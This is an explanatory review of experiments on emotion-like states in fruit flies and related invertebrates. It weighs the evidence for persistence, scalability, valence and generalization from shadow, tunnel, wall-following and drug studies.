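# Emotion-like states in fruit flies, crayfish and honeybees, and what they imply for artificial agents

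## What counts as an emotion-like state in an animal

An emotion-like state is an internal state that changes an animal's behaviour in the way an emotion does, whether or not the animal feels anything. Darwin wrote in 1872 that even insects express anger, terror, jealousy and love, but he relied mostly on his own impressions of their behaviour. In the last fifteen years biologists have tried to replace impressions with experiments, and much of the argument now relies on three experiments on animals with small nervous systems. Researchers passed a shadow over fruit flies, gave crayfish electric shocks before putting them in a maze with lit and dark arms, and shook honeybees before offering them ambiguous odours.

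A fly jumps when a shadow crosses it, and a thermostat also reacts when someone opens a window. Whether the fly is in anything like an emotional state depends on how its reaction differs from the thermostat's, and much of the disagreement over the experiments stems from that question.

### Reflexes, thermostats and central states

A reflex is a fixed response to one kind of stimulus. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, gives the example of the knee-jerk, in which the leg either kicks or stays still. Fear has much more varied causes and responses. A tiger, a person with a gun, or the expectation of either can cause it, and the frightened person may hide, run or fight. Adolphs places emotions between reflexes, which are too rigid for most dangers, and deliberate planning, which is too slow for a charging tiger.

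Simple feedback control does a little more than a reflex and can resemble a state, even when nothing inside the system lasts. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating whenever a room is colder than a set temperature. If someone opens a window for ten minutes in January, the heating stays on well after the window closes, and a better model heats harder the colder the room has become. The response therefore outlasts its cause and grows with it. But the heating stays on only because the sensor is still cold, and warming the sensor with a hand would stop it at once. The cold spell also doesn't affect how the thermostat responds to anything else, because it responds only to temperature. In *Animal emotion*, Paul and Mendl (2018) similarly caution that some long-lasting reactions in animals may simply be drawn-out responses to a stimulus.

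One view is that insects are bundles of reflexes joined by feedback loops. The best-known alternative comes from David Anderson, who studies neural circuits in flies and mice, and Ralph Adolphs, who studies emotion in people. Their paper *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (2014) defines an emotion as a central state, meaning a condition of the nervous system that particular stimuli set off and that causes behaviour, bodily changes and changes in how the animal processes information. William James argued in 1884 that a person feels afraid because he runs from the bear. For Anderson and Adolphs, the state comes first and causes the running, the racing heart and the fear that the person reports, though the behaviour can then alter the state.

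One test for telling a central state from a set of separate reactions comes from research on the fruit fly's daily clock. Mutations in the clock's own genes shift many bodily rhythms together, whereas a change to one of the clock's outputs shifts only that output. Likewise, interfering with an emotion-like state should change several behaviours at once and in a coordinated way. The test is demanding because the experimenter has to alter something inside the animal, not just watch it.

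### State and feeling

A feeling is the conscious experience that may or may not accompany an emotion-like state. People often confuse the two. Adolphs and Anderson (2018) argue in *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain* that this confusion is a main reason the study of animal emotion has struggled, because nobody has good criteria for studying conscious experience in animals. They propose studying the state without deciding whether the animal has the feeling. They point out that neuroscientists learned a great deal about vision from animals without first settling what it is like for an animal to see.

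Some evidence suggests that even humans can be in an emotional state without feeling it. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, cite work in which stimuli too brief or faint for people to notice still triggered emotions. Knowing what an emotion is differs from both being in the state and feeling it. Adolphs describes a patient, S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Mammals need this structure for much of their fear. S.M. did not learn to fear a signal that predicted something unpleasant, and she handled snakes and spiders. Yet she could describe what frightens people and how they behave when it does. Adolphs remarks that in this respect she had just what a large language model would have. Her conscious fear also seemed to be missing, so her case shows that someone can have the concept of fear without the state,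 but not that the state can occur without the feeling.

Paul and Mendl (2025) explain in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* that researchers who write "fear-like" or "anxiety-like" are declining to take a position on what the animal experiences. The suffix in "emotion-like" serves the same purpose. Some researchers would avoid the word "emotion" for other animals altogether. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who has worked for decades on how mammals respond to threat, reserves it for conscious states and speaks of defensive or survival circuits in other animals. He accepts that these circuits exist and control behaviour, so much of his disagreement with Anderson and Adolphs is over the label.

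The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett (2019) raised a different objection in her review of Adolphs and Anderson's book on the neuroscience of emotion. She argued that they begin by assuming that emotions exist across the animal kingdom, and that a reader could substitute "bodily control" wherever they discuss the neurobiology of emotion and most sentences would still make sense. This objection has some force. If an animal can meet every criterion just by regulating its body well, calling the result emotion-like adds nothing, so the criteria have to require something beyond ordinary regulation.

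### The four emotion primitives

Anderson and Adolphs call their criteria emotion primitives, meaning evolutionary building blocks that different emotions share across species. Four of these primitives are the main criteria.

Scalability means that a stronger or more frequent cause produces a stronger state. Darwin noticed that a startled horse's reaction can range from a glance at an unexpected object to a violent leap aside. As the state intensifies, an animal may also switch to a different behavior. An octopus camouflages itself when it senses a distant threat, then squirts ink and jets away as the threat gets closer.

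Persistence means that the state outlasts the event that caused it. For example, a person's heart rate and stress hormone levels can stay high for many minutes after a fright. Anderson and Adolphs suggest that persistence may follow naturally from scalability in some circuits, because a circuit that adds up signals over time needs activity that continues between them. This slightly weakens the evidence from an animal that shows both features, since a single mechanism may produce both.

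Valence means that the state is positive or negative, and its clearest signs are approach and avoidance. For example, a calf goes to its mother for milk and backs away from something loud and moving. Valence alone is a very weak criterion, since even roundworms approach some smells and avoid others, and Adolphs now holds that reflexes already have valence.

Generalization means that a state caused in one situation changes behaviour in others. Someone who has narrowly escaped a car crash may jump at a slammed door half an hour later. Anderson and Adolphs also use the word more broadly, to mean that many causes can lead to the same state, which can have many effects. They single out the narrower sense as a way to tell whether an insect's response to a shadow is just a reflex. If the shadow has induced a lasting internal state, that state should affect what the insect does next in situations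 without a shadow. A thermostat doesn't generalize in this sense, even when it shows a fair degree of scalability and persistence.

The four features are deliberately defined without reference to fear or anxiety. With a mouse, a researcher can argue from shared ancestry, because frightened mice freeze, frightened people sometimes freeze, and both species need the amygdala to do so. Insects have no amygdala, so a researcher who starts by asking whether a fly is afraid soon ends up judging it by its resemblance to humans, as Darwin did. Anderson and Adolphs compare the problem to landing on Mars and wondering whether the inhabitants have emotions. They advise looking for the features that all emotions share and leaving open whether the state corresponds to any emotion with a human name.

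Such general criteria also admit states that few people would call emotions, most obviously hunger. In their review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, Devineni and Scaplen (2022) describe how a hungry fruit fly walks more, prefers cooler places, becomes more sensitive to sugar and, after longer starvation, becomes less sensitive to bitter tastes. Hunger therefore comes in degrees and affects many behaviours at once, but Devineni and Scaplen class it as a homeostatic state, one that reflects the body's needs, and treat emotion-like states separately. Adolphs excludes hunger and thirst because they are not about anything in the animal's surroundings. That seems a sensible distinction, but it adds a condition to the four primitives.

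### Seven building blocks

Baciadonna and colleagues work with a longer list. To persistence, scalability, valence and generalization they add global coordination, automaticity and social communication.

Global coordination means that the state engages the whole organism. A hiker who meets a grizzly bear, for example, has a faster heartbeat, widened eyes, sharpened attention and an urge to flee, all at once. Anderson and Adolphs included this spread of effects in their broader sense of generalization in 2014, so its separate entry in the longer list is mostly a new name. Automaticity means that the state changes behaviour quickly and without any decision. This helps distinguish emotions from deliberate action, but not from reflexes, which are also automatic. Social communication means that the state produces signals that inform or influence others. For example, a honeybee that has met a hornet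 at a patch of flowers returns to the hive and gives a vibrating "stop signal", which discourages other bees from dancing to advertise the place. Anderson and Adolphs regard this function as common in emotional expression but not universal, and a solitary animal that failed to signal could still qualify.

The seven-item list is therefore not a much stricter test than the four-item one, but it does lead researchers to measure several things in the same animal. Baciadonna and colleagues insist on this because they think no single kind of measurement can establish whether an animal has an emotion-like state.

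Generalization also means different things in the two lists. Baciadonna and colleagues describe it as the "transfer of responses to similar stimuli". In the study of learning, this usually means that an animal trained to avoid one odour also avoids similar odours, though less strongly the less similar they are. The curve showing this decline is called a generalization gradient. Anderson and Adolphs mean that a state carries over into situations that do not resemble its cause. An animal could have a generalization gradient without having an emotion-like state, so the difference matters when the evidence consists of responses to ambiguous odours.

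### Two senses of threshold

Any claim that flies or crayfish "qualify" depends on a threshold, and writers on the subject use that idea in two ways. In one sense, the threshold is a list of behavioural features, though it is not always clear how many of them an animal must show. Anderson and Adolphs proposed, as a starting point, looking for behaviours that show "some or all" of the features, while Paul and Mendl read them as granting emotion to species that show all four.

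The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, where a reward is anything an animal will work for. The work has to involve a learned action, so a single cell swimming towards food along a chemical gradient does not count. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who study learning in rats, tie emotion to a more demanding ability, knowing which particular reward an action will bring. When Paul and Mendl surveyed the field in 2018, nobody had repeated the key experiments for that definition in any animal other than the rat. As Paul and Mendl acknowledge, where emotion begins in the animal kingdom therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

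In the other sense, the threshold is a minimum of complexity or integration inside the system. Adolphs describes it as a "fan-in/fan-out" architecture. Many different sensory signals converge on a central representation, such as one of threat, which has far fewer dimensions than the signals. This representation then drives many different responses. The circuits behind a crayfish's escape tail-flick do not qualify, because a few neurons, sometimes only one, respond to a narrow set of stimuli and trigger the whole movement. Zebrafish larvae hunting microscopic prey are a harder case, because their behaviour is coordinated and persistent, as emotional behaviour is. Adolphs still rules it out because the circuit behind it is too simple.

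An animal can meet one threshold but not the other, as the zebrafish shows. A researcher can apply the behavioural list to anything whose behaviour a camera can record, but needs to know a good deal about its wiring to apply the structural threshold. Adolphs does not claim to know exactly where the structural threshold lies. He expects a range of intermediate cases between reflexes and emotions, including the courtship displays of birds, and suspects that the final placement of the threshold will depend more on convention than on discovery.

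### Neuromodulators and the three experiments

Part of the evidence is chemical. Neurons mostly pass fast signals to particular neighbours. A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes how whole circuits respond to those signals, often for much longer than the signals last. The most important here are serotonin, dopamine and octopamine. In a hungry fruit fly, for example, dopamine strengthens the output of the neurons that detect sugar, and a fall in octopamine makes those that detect bitterness less active. The first change appears within six hours without food, while the second takes at least a day. Only cells with the right receptors respond to a neuromodulator, so the brain can adjust the effect everywhere by releasing more of the chemical, or in one place by changing the number of receptors.

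Neuromodulators are natural candidates for the mechanism behind an emotion-like state because their effects can last and can change many behaviours together. Adolphs also points to recurrent circuits, in which neurons keep one another active after the stimulus has gone. The same neuromodulator can have different functions in different species. In honeybees and crickets, octopamine signals reward and dopamine signals punishment, while in fruit flies different groups of dopamine neurons signal each.

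The three experiments test different primitives. The fly experiment most directly tests scalability and persistence, because the researchers could repeat the shadow and watch what the flies did after it had gone. The crayfish experiment mainly tests valence, measured by how much the crayfish avoid the lit arms, and adds a chemical test using an anxiolytic, a drug that reduces anxiety in humans. The honeybee experiment most directly tests generalization. Shaking has nothing to do with odours, so if it changes how a bee responds to an ambiguous odour, something must have carried over from the first situation to the second.

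The state that carries over might be closer to a mood than an emotion. Baciadonna and colleagues describe a mood as longer-lasting, weaker and more diffuse than an emotion, with no specific trigger. Adolphs attributes many biases in decision-making to moods or other affective states, and leaves them out of his account of emotional behaviour.

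## Behaviour after a threat: fruit flies under a passing shadow

A fruit fly that jumps away from a single shadow may be showing only a reflex. Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) therefore passed a shadow over flies several times and recorded their behaviour between passes and after the last one. They reported that the flies ran faster and hopped more with repeated passes, and that hungry flies stayed away from food for a while after the shadows stopped. The researchers concluded that the flies were in a lasting internal state, possibly analogous to fear in mammals.

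### The arena and the paddle

The flies walked in an enclosed arena while a dark paddle swept overhead. Many animals defend themselves against things that move above them, so the researchers meant the paddle to resemble a passing predator. Most earlier work on escape in flies used a looming stimulus, a dark disc that expands as if something were coming straight down, rather than a shadow that moves past.

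The enclosure kept the flies from leaving after the first shadow, as a fly in a kitchen usually does. They could still run or hop, and the researchers could expose the same animals to as many shadows as they liked, at any spacing. Tracking software followed the flies' positions. The main measurements were walking speed, how often the flies hopped, and whether they froze. Gibson and colleagues called the procedure ReVSA, for repetitive visual stimulus-induced arousal.

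Gibson and colleagues found that flies walked faster and hopped more as the number and frequency of shadows increased, and that both measures stayed raised for a time after the shadows stopped. The flies froze only occasionally. A video accompanying Caltech's press release about the experiment, *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, shows a single fly walking back and forth and grooming briefly until the shadow passes. It jumps, holds its wings and legs still for about five seconds, and then suddenly escapes. The escape is more interesting than the jump because it happens several seconds after the shadow has gone. One video is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the lasting response that the experiment was meant to find.

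The effect of the shadows' spacing is better evidence of persistence than the effect of their number. If the fly returned to exactly its earlier state after each shadow, every shadow would set off the same burst of running, however soon it followed the last. So if shadows spaced more closely in time make the fly run faster, some effect of one shadow must last until the next arrives.

A fly's speed could climb over repeated shadows even if nothing persists between them except the running. If a burst of running takes a few seconds to die away, a shadow that arrives within those seconds adds a new burst to what is left of the old one. Gibson and colleagues could reproduce their results with a leaky integrator, a quantity that adds up its inputs and decays steadily between them. But that quantity might just as easily be in the circuits that drive the legs as in a central state that governs many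 behaviours.

When several flies share an arena, their average speed can rise because each fly runs faster or because more flies start running. Only the first is scalability in Anderson and Adolphs's sense, which refers to the intensity of a state within one animal. Even if each fly had a fixed response and its own trigger point, the average would rise smoothly as more shadows passed and more flies reached their trigger points. Flies that react by freezing complicate the average further by lowering it.

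### How the feeding test works

The running and hopping could both be part of one escape programme. The feeding test was meant to show that the shadows also affected another behaviour.

Gibson and colleagues let hungry flies gather on a patch of food in the arena, then passed the paddle over them, and the flies left the food. Photographs in *Study reveals fruit flies exhibit the building blocks of emotion* (2015), the Caltech release as carried by Phys.org, show the flies' positions after zero, three and five shadows, and the caption describes the dispersal as graded. After the shadows stopped, the researchers measured how long the flies took to come back. The delay was significant, and it was longer after more shadows.

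The flies' delay in returning to the food is the most important result in the experiment. The shadow is gone, the flies are still hungry, and the food is where it was, so a simple reflex account predicts that they would turn round and eat at once.

Gibson and colleagues matched these results to the emotion primitives. Their evidence for scalability was that flies moved faster, hopped more and stayed away from food longer after more shadows. Their evidence for persistence was that the flies kept running and delayed their return to the food. The shadows also drove the flies off food, which the researchers took as a sign of negative valence, and of generalization, because the shadows interrupted feeding as well as ordinary walking.

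It is less clear how long the state lasted. According to Caltech's release, the flies left the food for "several seconds" and ran around until their arousal had decayed. In the same release, Anderson said the shadows could influence the flies' behaviour for minutes after the threat had passed. The difference matters for inferring an emotion-like state, because many ordinary processes in eyes, muscles and local circuits take a few seconds to settle, but far fewer would keep a fly from its food for minutes.

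### Does leaving food show negative valence?

Gibson argues that the flies gave up something they wanted when they left the food. "They are starving and they want to eat," he told Vice. A hungry fly has a strong reason to stay on food, so whatever makes it leave must be stronger. Researchers use the same reasoning with larger animals, measuring how bad something is for an animal by how much food it gives up to avoid it.

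But a fly would also leave the food if the shadow simply triggered vigorous walking, whether the shadow was bad, good or neutral to the fly. In that case, hungry flies leaving would show only that the walking is hard to suppress.

Flies can also walk more for reasons unrelated to predators. In *Locomotion Induced by Spatial Restriction in Adult Drosophila*, researchers placed flies one at a time in large or small circular arenas. After five minutes to settle, seven of nine wild-type males in the large arenas barely changed position over a minute of filming, while all of the males in the small arenas kept walking, with no threat present. Confinement alone can therefore produce persistent walking, at least in males, so an experiment that uses a small enclosure has to compare flies that have seen shadows with flies in the same enclosure that have not. The photographs of the food patch include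 that comparison. One shows flies that had seen no shadows still on the food, so confinement alone evidently didn't empty the patch.

Darkness alone also makes flies move. In *A simple high-throughput method for automated detection of Drosophila melanogaster light-dependent behaviours*, researchers kept flies under constant white light and turned it off for one second every half hour, six times in all. Wild-type flies and a white-eyed laboratory strain moved more after the blackouts. A paddle passing overhead also dims the light, so some of the extra walking under it may be a response to dimming. Dimming is a less likely explanation for the hopping, because the flies did not jump after the blackouts.

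Experimenters can distinguish avoidance from general restlessness by giving the fly room to move away from the threat. In *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, de la Flor, Chen and colleagues (2017) put a caged predator in the middle of a circular arena. The flies kept away from a jumping spider and from a mantis, although their ancestors had lived in laboratories for decades without meeting either. The direction of their movement is evidence of avoidance, because a fly that was only restless would have no reason to prefer the edge of the arena when there was a spider at the centre. But the flies also explored more after seeing a predator, so extra walking in the presence of a threat may partly be investigation, and a fly that runs around after a shadow passes is not necessarily fleeing.

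A shadow that passes over the whole arena leaves flies no safe side to choose. The case for negative valence therefore rests on their leaving the food and on their other responses, chiefly hopping and freezing, which they also show when a looming disc threatens them. Freezing is useful evidence because a stimulus that only increased walking would not cause it. Together, these responses make a negative state the more likely explanation. Leaving the food would be weak evidence without the hopping and freezing, but it would be much stronger if an experiment showed that a harmless stimulus raised the flies' speed by the same amount without driving them off food.

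### What else could delay the return?

The most awkward alternative explanation is that the flies could keep one another running, much as a cold room keeps a thermostat's heating on. When a shadow sends a group of flies running, the paddle goes away, but each fly is now surrounded by small, dark, fast-moving objects. These could keep it running until its neighbours calm down. More shadows would set more flies running, so the group would take longer to settle. The group would then show persistence and scalability even if the shadow had no lasting effect on any single fly.

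Testing flies alone can exclude this. The Caltech video shows that a lone fly will jump, freeze and then escape. *Speed dependent descending control of freezing behavior in Drosophila melanogaster* (Zacarias, Namiki and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger test, in which lone flies each saw 20 looming discs in five minutes. A fly's response depended on how fast it was walking when the threat appeared. Flies clearly don't need company to react defensively. These observations tell us less about the return to food, since a fly that freezes alone might still be influenced by other flies when deciding whether to go back to a meal.

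An after-effect in the eyes seems less likely. If a visual neuron stays active or more sensitive for some seconds after a shadow, the fly is still receiving a signal that something is overhead, just as a person sees a spot after a camera flash. But sensory systems more often adapt to repetition, responding less to the fifth stimulus than to the first, while the flies responded more. An after-effect that grows with repetition is possible but would be unusual, and it would also have to stop a hungry fly from responding to the smell and taste of food.

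Muscle fatigue could explain why flies that had seen more shadows took longer to walk back, but tired flies should also slow down, and these flies ran faster. It is more plausible that a fly can't stop running at once, and that the delay is the time it takes to wind down. In that case the delay and the higher speed are two measurements of the same effect. One way to check is to look at flies that happen to cross the food while still running. If a fly slows down and eats as soon as it touches the food, the shadow affected only its running. If it keeps going, something has also reduced its feeding, and the idea of a state that coordinates several behaviours becomes much more plausible.

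The flies may also have learned to treat the food patch as dangerous, because the shadows fell while they were on it. More shadows would then give them more chances to learn this and keep them away longer. That would be a kind of persistence, but it would come from a memory of a location, which a fly could have while otherwise calm.

Thornquist wrote in *Can flies feel fear* that the persistence of the behaviour "is clearly not due to a reflex". If a reflex is a response that begins and ends with its stimulus, he is right, and the persistence is good evidence against one. It is weaker evidence for a central state, because continued movement, alarm among neighbouring flies and a memory of the patch would also outlast the shadow.

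### Feeding and generalization

The Caltech release lists five primitives and the published abstract lists four, because the release splits generalization in two. The first type is generalization to a different context, as when a gunshot interrupts someone's lunch. The second is "trans-situationality", as when the same person later jumps because a car backfires.

The feeding test resembles the example of the interrupted lunch. The stimulus is still the shadow, but it now interrupts a different activity. A reflex can also interrupt a meal. A person who touches a hot plate while eating will drop the fork, but nobody would call that reaction an emotion just because it interrupted the meal. The release reports that the flies displayed all five primitives, but the feeding results don't include a response to a different stimulus, comparable to the backfiring car.

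The delay comes closer to showing an internal state, because the fly still responds differently to food after the shadows have stopped. This is partly the carry-over that Anderson and Adolphs had proposed for telling a state from a reflex. But the shadow and the food occurred in the same place at the same time, so the fly could have remembered the food patch as dangerous. A stronger experiment would expose flies to shadows in one arena, then offer them food in a second arena they had never seen. Memory of a dangerous food patch could not explain a delay there. Testing each fly alone would also rule out the influence of other flies.

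A later paper, *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons*, reports that a threat makes flies averse to visual objects. Flies can evidently carry the effects of a threat into their response to something else, which makes Gibson and colleagues' interpretation more believable, though the finding doesn't show that the paddle's shadow has the same effect.

None of these alternatives concerns feeling, and Gibson and colleagues did not claim to have shown that flies feel anything. Gibson said that their work can address the mechanisms and functional properties of emotion states, but that "we cannot get at the question of whether or not flies have feelings". He cautioned against attributing human fear to flies because their brains and evolutionary history are very different from ours, so even if flies were proven to have emotions, they would probably not have the same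 ones as people. The researchers accordingly qualified the comparison with fear in their published abstract with the word "possibly".

### One fly to a tunnel

A newer experiment tested flies alone and timed each reaction far more precisely. Kajtor, Billes and colleagues (2025), in *Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson's disease*, built an arena of 13 parallel tunnels, each about 52 mm long, 5 mm wide and 1.5 mm high, with one fly in each. The ceiling was too low for the flies to jump or fly, and metal walls kept light from spreading between the tunnels. In place of a paddle, a screen above the arena showed a red panel that slid in from the side over a yellow background, stayed for two seconds and slid out again. Red looks dark to a fly but left enough light for the camera underneath.

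Each session lasted 40 minutes and included 40 shadows. The gaps between them were irregular, with a mean of 52.2 seconds, so that the flies couldn't learn when to expect the next one. The camera took 100 frames a second, and the researchers sorted each reaction by what the fly did within a second of the shadow's appearance. They classed the reaction as stopping if a walking fly came to a halt, slowing down if it lost speed without halting, and speeding up if its first response was to accelerate. If the fly's acceleration never reached 200 mm/s² in either direction, they counted it as no reaction.

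The flies made all of these responses. In one control group of 92, flies stopped on 43 per cent of trials, or about 17 of the 40 shadows. A fly's response depended heavily on how fast it was already moving. Flies that were standing still or walking slower than 5 mm/s mostly ran or did nothing. Stopping was most common between 5 and 13 mm/s, and slowing down became more frequent at higher speeds. Zacarias and colleagues had found a similar dependence with looming discs, and Kajtor and colleagues concluded that both the discs and passing shadows count as threats to a fly.

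It is hard to infer an emotion-like state from the variety of a fly's responses. Anderson and Adolphs expect such a state to lead to different actions in different circumstances, and a fly that sometimes freezes and sometimes runs seems to fit, but a rule as simple as "stop if walking at medium speed, run if nearly still" would produce much of the same variety. The rule would also make repeated shadows seem to change the fly's state. The first shadow speeds the fly up, and it responds differently to the next one only because it is walking faster.

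Kajtor and colleagues were mainly interested in Parkinson's disease, in which neurons that make dopamine die. They compared ordinary flies with flies carrying human genes linked to the disease and flies with mutations in their dopamine receptors. Flies with a mutant human Parkin gene walked about 25 per cent slower than controls even before the shadow appeared, and the proportion of shadows they did not react to was 30 per cent higher. Simulations in which reactions depended only on walking speed did not match the behaviour of four of the five mutant lines, so walking speed does not fully explain how flies react.

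The effect on freezing depended on the genetic method. When the Parkin gene was active in neurons that make dopamine or serotonin, the flies stopped on 38 per cent of trials, less often than controls. When researchers restricted its activity to dopamine neurons, using either of two other genetic tools, the flies stopped about 16 per cent more often than their own controls. Walking speed fell with all three methods. Freezing is therefore probably a less dependable sign of a fly's condition than speed, which matters when freezing is part of the evidence for an emotion-like state.

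The experiment shows very little about persistence. The researchers classified only the flies' reactions in the first second after the shadow arrived, and the shadow stayed for two seconds. Their analysis therefore leaves out what the flies did after the shadow left, which is what interested Gibson and colleagues.

The closest measure is how long a fly stayed still after stopping. Flies with a mutant human gene for alpha-synuclein, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, stopped about as often as controls but stayed still for more than twice as long. This could be a longer-lasting defensive state, but because these flies have a disturbed dopamine system, it could equally be difficulty in starting to walk again, a familiar symptom of Parkinson's.

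Further analysis of the recordings could help show whether a shadow's effect on a fly carries over to the next shadow. Kajtor and colleagues drew the gaps between shadows from a roughly exponential distribution, so many were short and a few were long. With an exactly exponential distribution, about one gap in six would have been shorter than ten seconds and about one in ten longer than two minutes. If a shadow leaves a fly in a state that lasts for some seconds, the fly should walk differently just before the next shadow after a short gap than after a long one. It should also react differently to that shadow, even after allowing for its speed. If the state lasts for minutes, as Anderson suggested, it should build up over the session, and flies should behave differently at the thirtieth shadow than at the first, though tiredness or habituation might have the same effect. The data are public,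 and each fly was alone in its tunnel, so other flies could not have caused any carry-over between shadows.

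## Genes, neurons and drugs in fruit flies under stress

To find out whether a single internal cause makes a fly run, freeze and become reluctant to eat under a shadow, researchers have to change something inside the fly, because even precise filming cannot show this. If switching off a group of neurons stops flies from responding to a threat, the response depends on those neurons. If switching on the same neurons makes an unthreatened fly behave as if threatened, their activity is enough to produce the response. Researchers can run the same two tests with genes and drugs.

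The tests can mislead, though. Paralysing a fly's legs stops it from running from a shadow, and stimulating its leg muscles makes it move, but neither result shows an emotion-like state in the legs. An intervention that alters a central state should change several behaviours together, as altering the fly's daily clock does.

### Keeping to the wall

A mouse in an open box tends to stay near the walls, and researchers usually take a stronger tendency as a sign of anxiety. Fruit flies in an enclosed arena also stay near the walls. Mohammad, Aryal and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient Anxiety Pathways Influence Drosophila Defense Behaviors*, asked whether the drugs, genes and stresses that strengthen or weaken this tendency in rodents do the same in flies. They filmed flies for ten minutes in glass-topped square arenas about a centimetre across and measured how far each fly kept from the centre.

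Flies fed diazepam stayed closer to the centre of the arena than untreated flies. In mammals, diazepam acts on receptors for GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons, and a 2025 review, *Drosophila melanogaster as a neurobehavioral model for sex differences in stress response*, notes that flies have a matching receptor gene. Mohammad and colleagues divided the difference between treated and untreated animals by the variation among individuals, so that they could compare millimetres in a fly arena with the various measures used in rodents. The result was −0.83 for flies and −0.85 for rodents, the latter from 382 published experiments. If the distances follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average treated fly nearer the centre than about 80 per cent of untreated flies.

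The genetic tests mostly concerned serotonin. After a neuron releases serotonin, a transporter protein pumps it back in, so serotonin should linger between neurons in flies with less of the transporter. Mohammad and colleagues reduced the transporter with RNA interference, which destroys the messages a cell makes from a particular gene. These flies kept closer to the wall, with effects of 0.63 and 0.48 for two versions of the technique, and flies with extra transporter kept further from it (−0.53). Mice without the transporter gene are likewise more anxious, and mice with extra transporter are less so. Heat, physical restraint and ten days alone also pushed flies towards the wall.

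The researchers then tried nine of their interventions in a second test, which let flies choose between light and dark. All nine shifted the flies' preference in the direction expected from rodents, although three of the shifts were not statistically significant. This strengthens the case considerably, because the interventions changed more than one behaviour. Changes in walking speed don't explain the results well. Across the interventions, they accounted for less than 40 per cent of the variation in wall-following and about 10 per cent of the variation in light preference.

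The effect of an intervention on wall-following also predicted its effect on rodent anxiety quite closely, with an R² of 0.77 across nine interventions (1 would be a perfect fit). This may slightly overstate the match. Flies have two receptors that resemble the mouse serotonin receptor in question. Altering 5-HT1B changed wall-following about as much as altering the mouse receptor changes anxiety, but altering 5-HT1A had very little effect. The nine interventions in the light/dark test included only 5-HT1B, and with so few data points, one or two mismatches would noticeably lower the fit.

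Mohammad and colleagues also screened 17 fly versions of genes that a mouse experiment had linked to anxiety. Lowering the expression of four of them reduced wall-following, while doing the same to 17 randomly chosen genes had no real effect. The random set is a good control, but a difference of four genes to none is only modest evidence that the mouse findings apply to flies.

### Stress that outlasts its cause

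Ten years later a group in Würzburg repeated parts of this work and added many more kinds of stress. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) put single male flies in round arenas one centimetre wide and filmed them for ten minutes. They took each fly's distance from the centre as a sign of valence and the total distance it walked as a sign of arousal.

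In the harshest treatment, flies spent a day alone, without food, on a vibrating platform that kept them awake. Afterwards they walked more and kept closer to the wall. A day with food, rest and female company returned both measures to their starting levels. Isolation and starvation each had these effects on their own, and the effects grew with longer treatment, which fits scalability.

The starvation and sleep-loss results are weak evidence that a state persists after its cause ends, because a starved fly is still hungry when it enters the arena and a fly that has lost a day's sleep is still tired. Brief shocks provide better evidence. When the researchers rapped the arena five times on the edge of a table, the flies moved closer to the wall, and a second round of rapping strengthened the effect and made them walk more. By 30 minutes later both measures had returned to the level of undisturbed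 flies, and they were still there at 60 minutes. The effect probably lasted for minutes, since a reaction of only a few seconds would hardly have shown in a ten-minute recording.

Because the rapping took place in the test arena, the flies might simply have learned that the arena was a bad place. The ten electric shocks, given one minute apart, had the same drawback. But flies put back in the arena the next day behaved as they had before the shocks, so any such memory must have faded within a day. Rapping a vial and then moving the flies to an arena they had never seen would be a cleaner test.

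The researchers also intervened in the brain directly, through dopamine neurons known as the PAM cluster, which signal reward in flies. They gave these neurons a heat-sensitive protein so that warming the fly would either stop them from transmitting or make them fire. With the neurons silenced, flies kept closer to the wall but walked no more than usual. After a night of forced activity in the same neurons, flies kept further from the wall and also walked less. Before that second test, the flies had spent three hours at a cooler temperature that should have let the neurons return to normal, so the change in behaviour outlasted the activation. (A whole night of forced firing might also alter the neurons themselves, which would be a less interesting reason for the effect to last.)

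Changing the neurons that signal reward changed where flies walked, even though the arena held no food, mate or other reward. This is the best evidence in the experiment that wall-following is related to valence. Activating the neurons that make another chemical, neuropeptide F, moved flies away from the wall, but silencing them had no effect. Their activity can evidently reduce wall-following, but a fly's ordinary level doesn't depend on it.

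The claim that total walking measures arousal is weaker. One of the journal's reviewers objected that hunger, exhaustion and sexual motivation all change how much a fly walks. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues replied that they could not say whether walking reflects an emotional state in every case, and asked what evidence there was that a hungry fly's restlessness is not emotion-like. But hunger already explains why a starved fly walks, so anyone who claims the fly is also in an emotion-like state needs separate evidence for it.

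### Diazepam and the serotonin transporter

Two of the 2026 results matter particularly because they were repeats of the 2016 work, and neither is straightforward.

The first is diazepam, which Mohammad and colleagues had dissolved in alcohol. Because the alcohol might also have affected the flies, Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues tested the two separately. Flies that drank alcohol kept slightly closer to the wall. The results section and the discussion both report that diazepam reduced wall-following, as in the 2016 study. But the legend of the figure showing the diazepam data describes an increase, and a stronger one than alcohol caused.

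The mistake is probably in the legend. Its sentence on diazepam closely follows the wording of the one on alcohol, and the text uses the decrease to argue that diazepam, not alcohol, must have caused the effect in 2016. The legends also contradict the text elsewhere, for example on whether older flies keep closer to the wall than very young ones. The numerical data published with the paper should settle the question. Until they are checked, the repeat adds little support to the 2016 finding.

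Even if a clean repeat found that flies respond to diazepam as mice do, the comparison would be limited, because the test doesn't always work in mice. In their reply to reviewers, Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues cited a survey of rodent research in which only 59 per cent of open-field tests with diazepam found a significant effect, though some of the others were presumably too small to detect one.

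The serotonin transporter results are a more serious problem. According to the results section of the 2026 paper, extra transporter reduced wall-following, as Mohammad and colleagues had found in 2016, but lowering the transporter also reduced it, whereas they had found an increase. According to the discussion section, both changes increased wall-following. In that case, the result for extra transporter contradicts the earlier work, so the two laboratories' results conflict either way. The conflict is hard to attribute to different genetic tools, because the Würzburg group used one of the two RNA-interference lines from the 2016 study.

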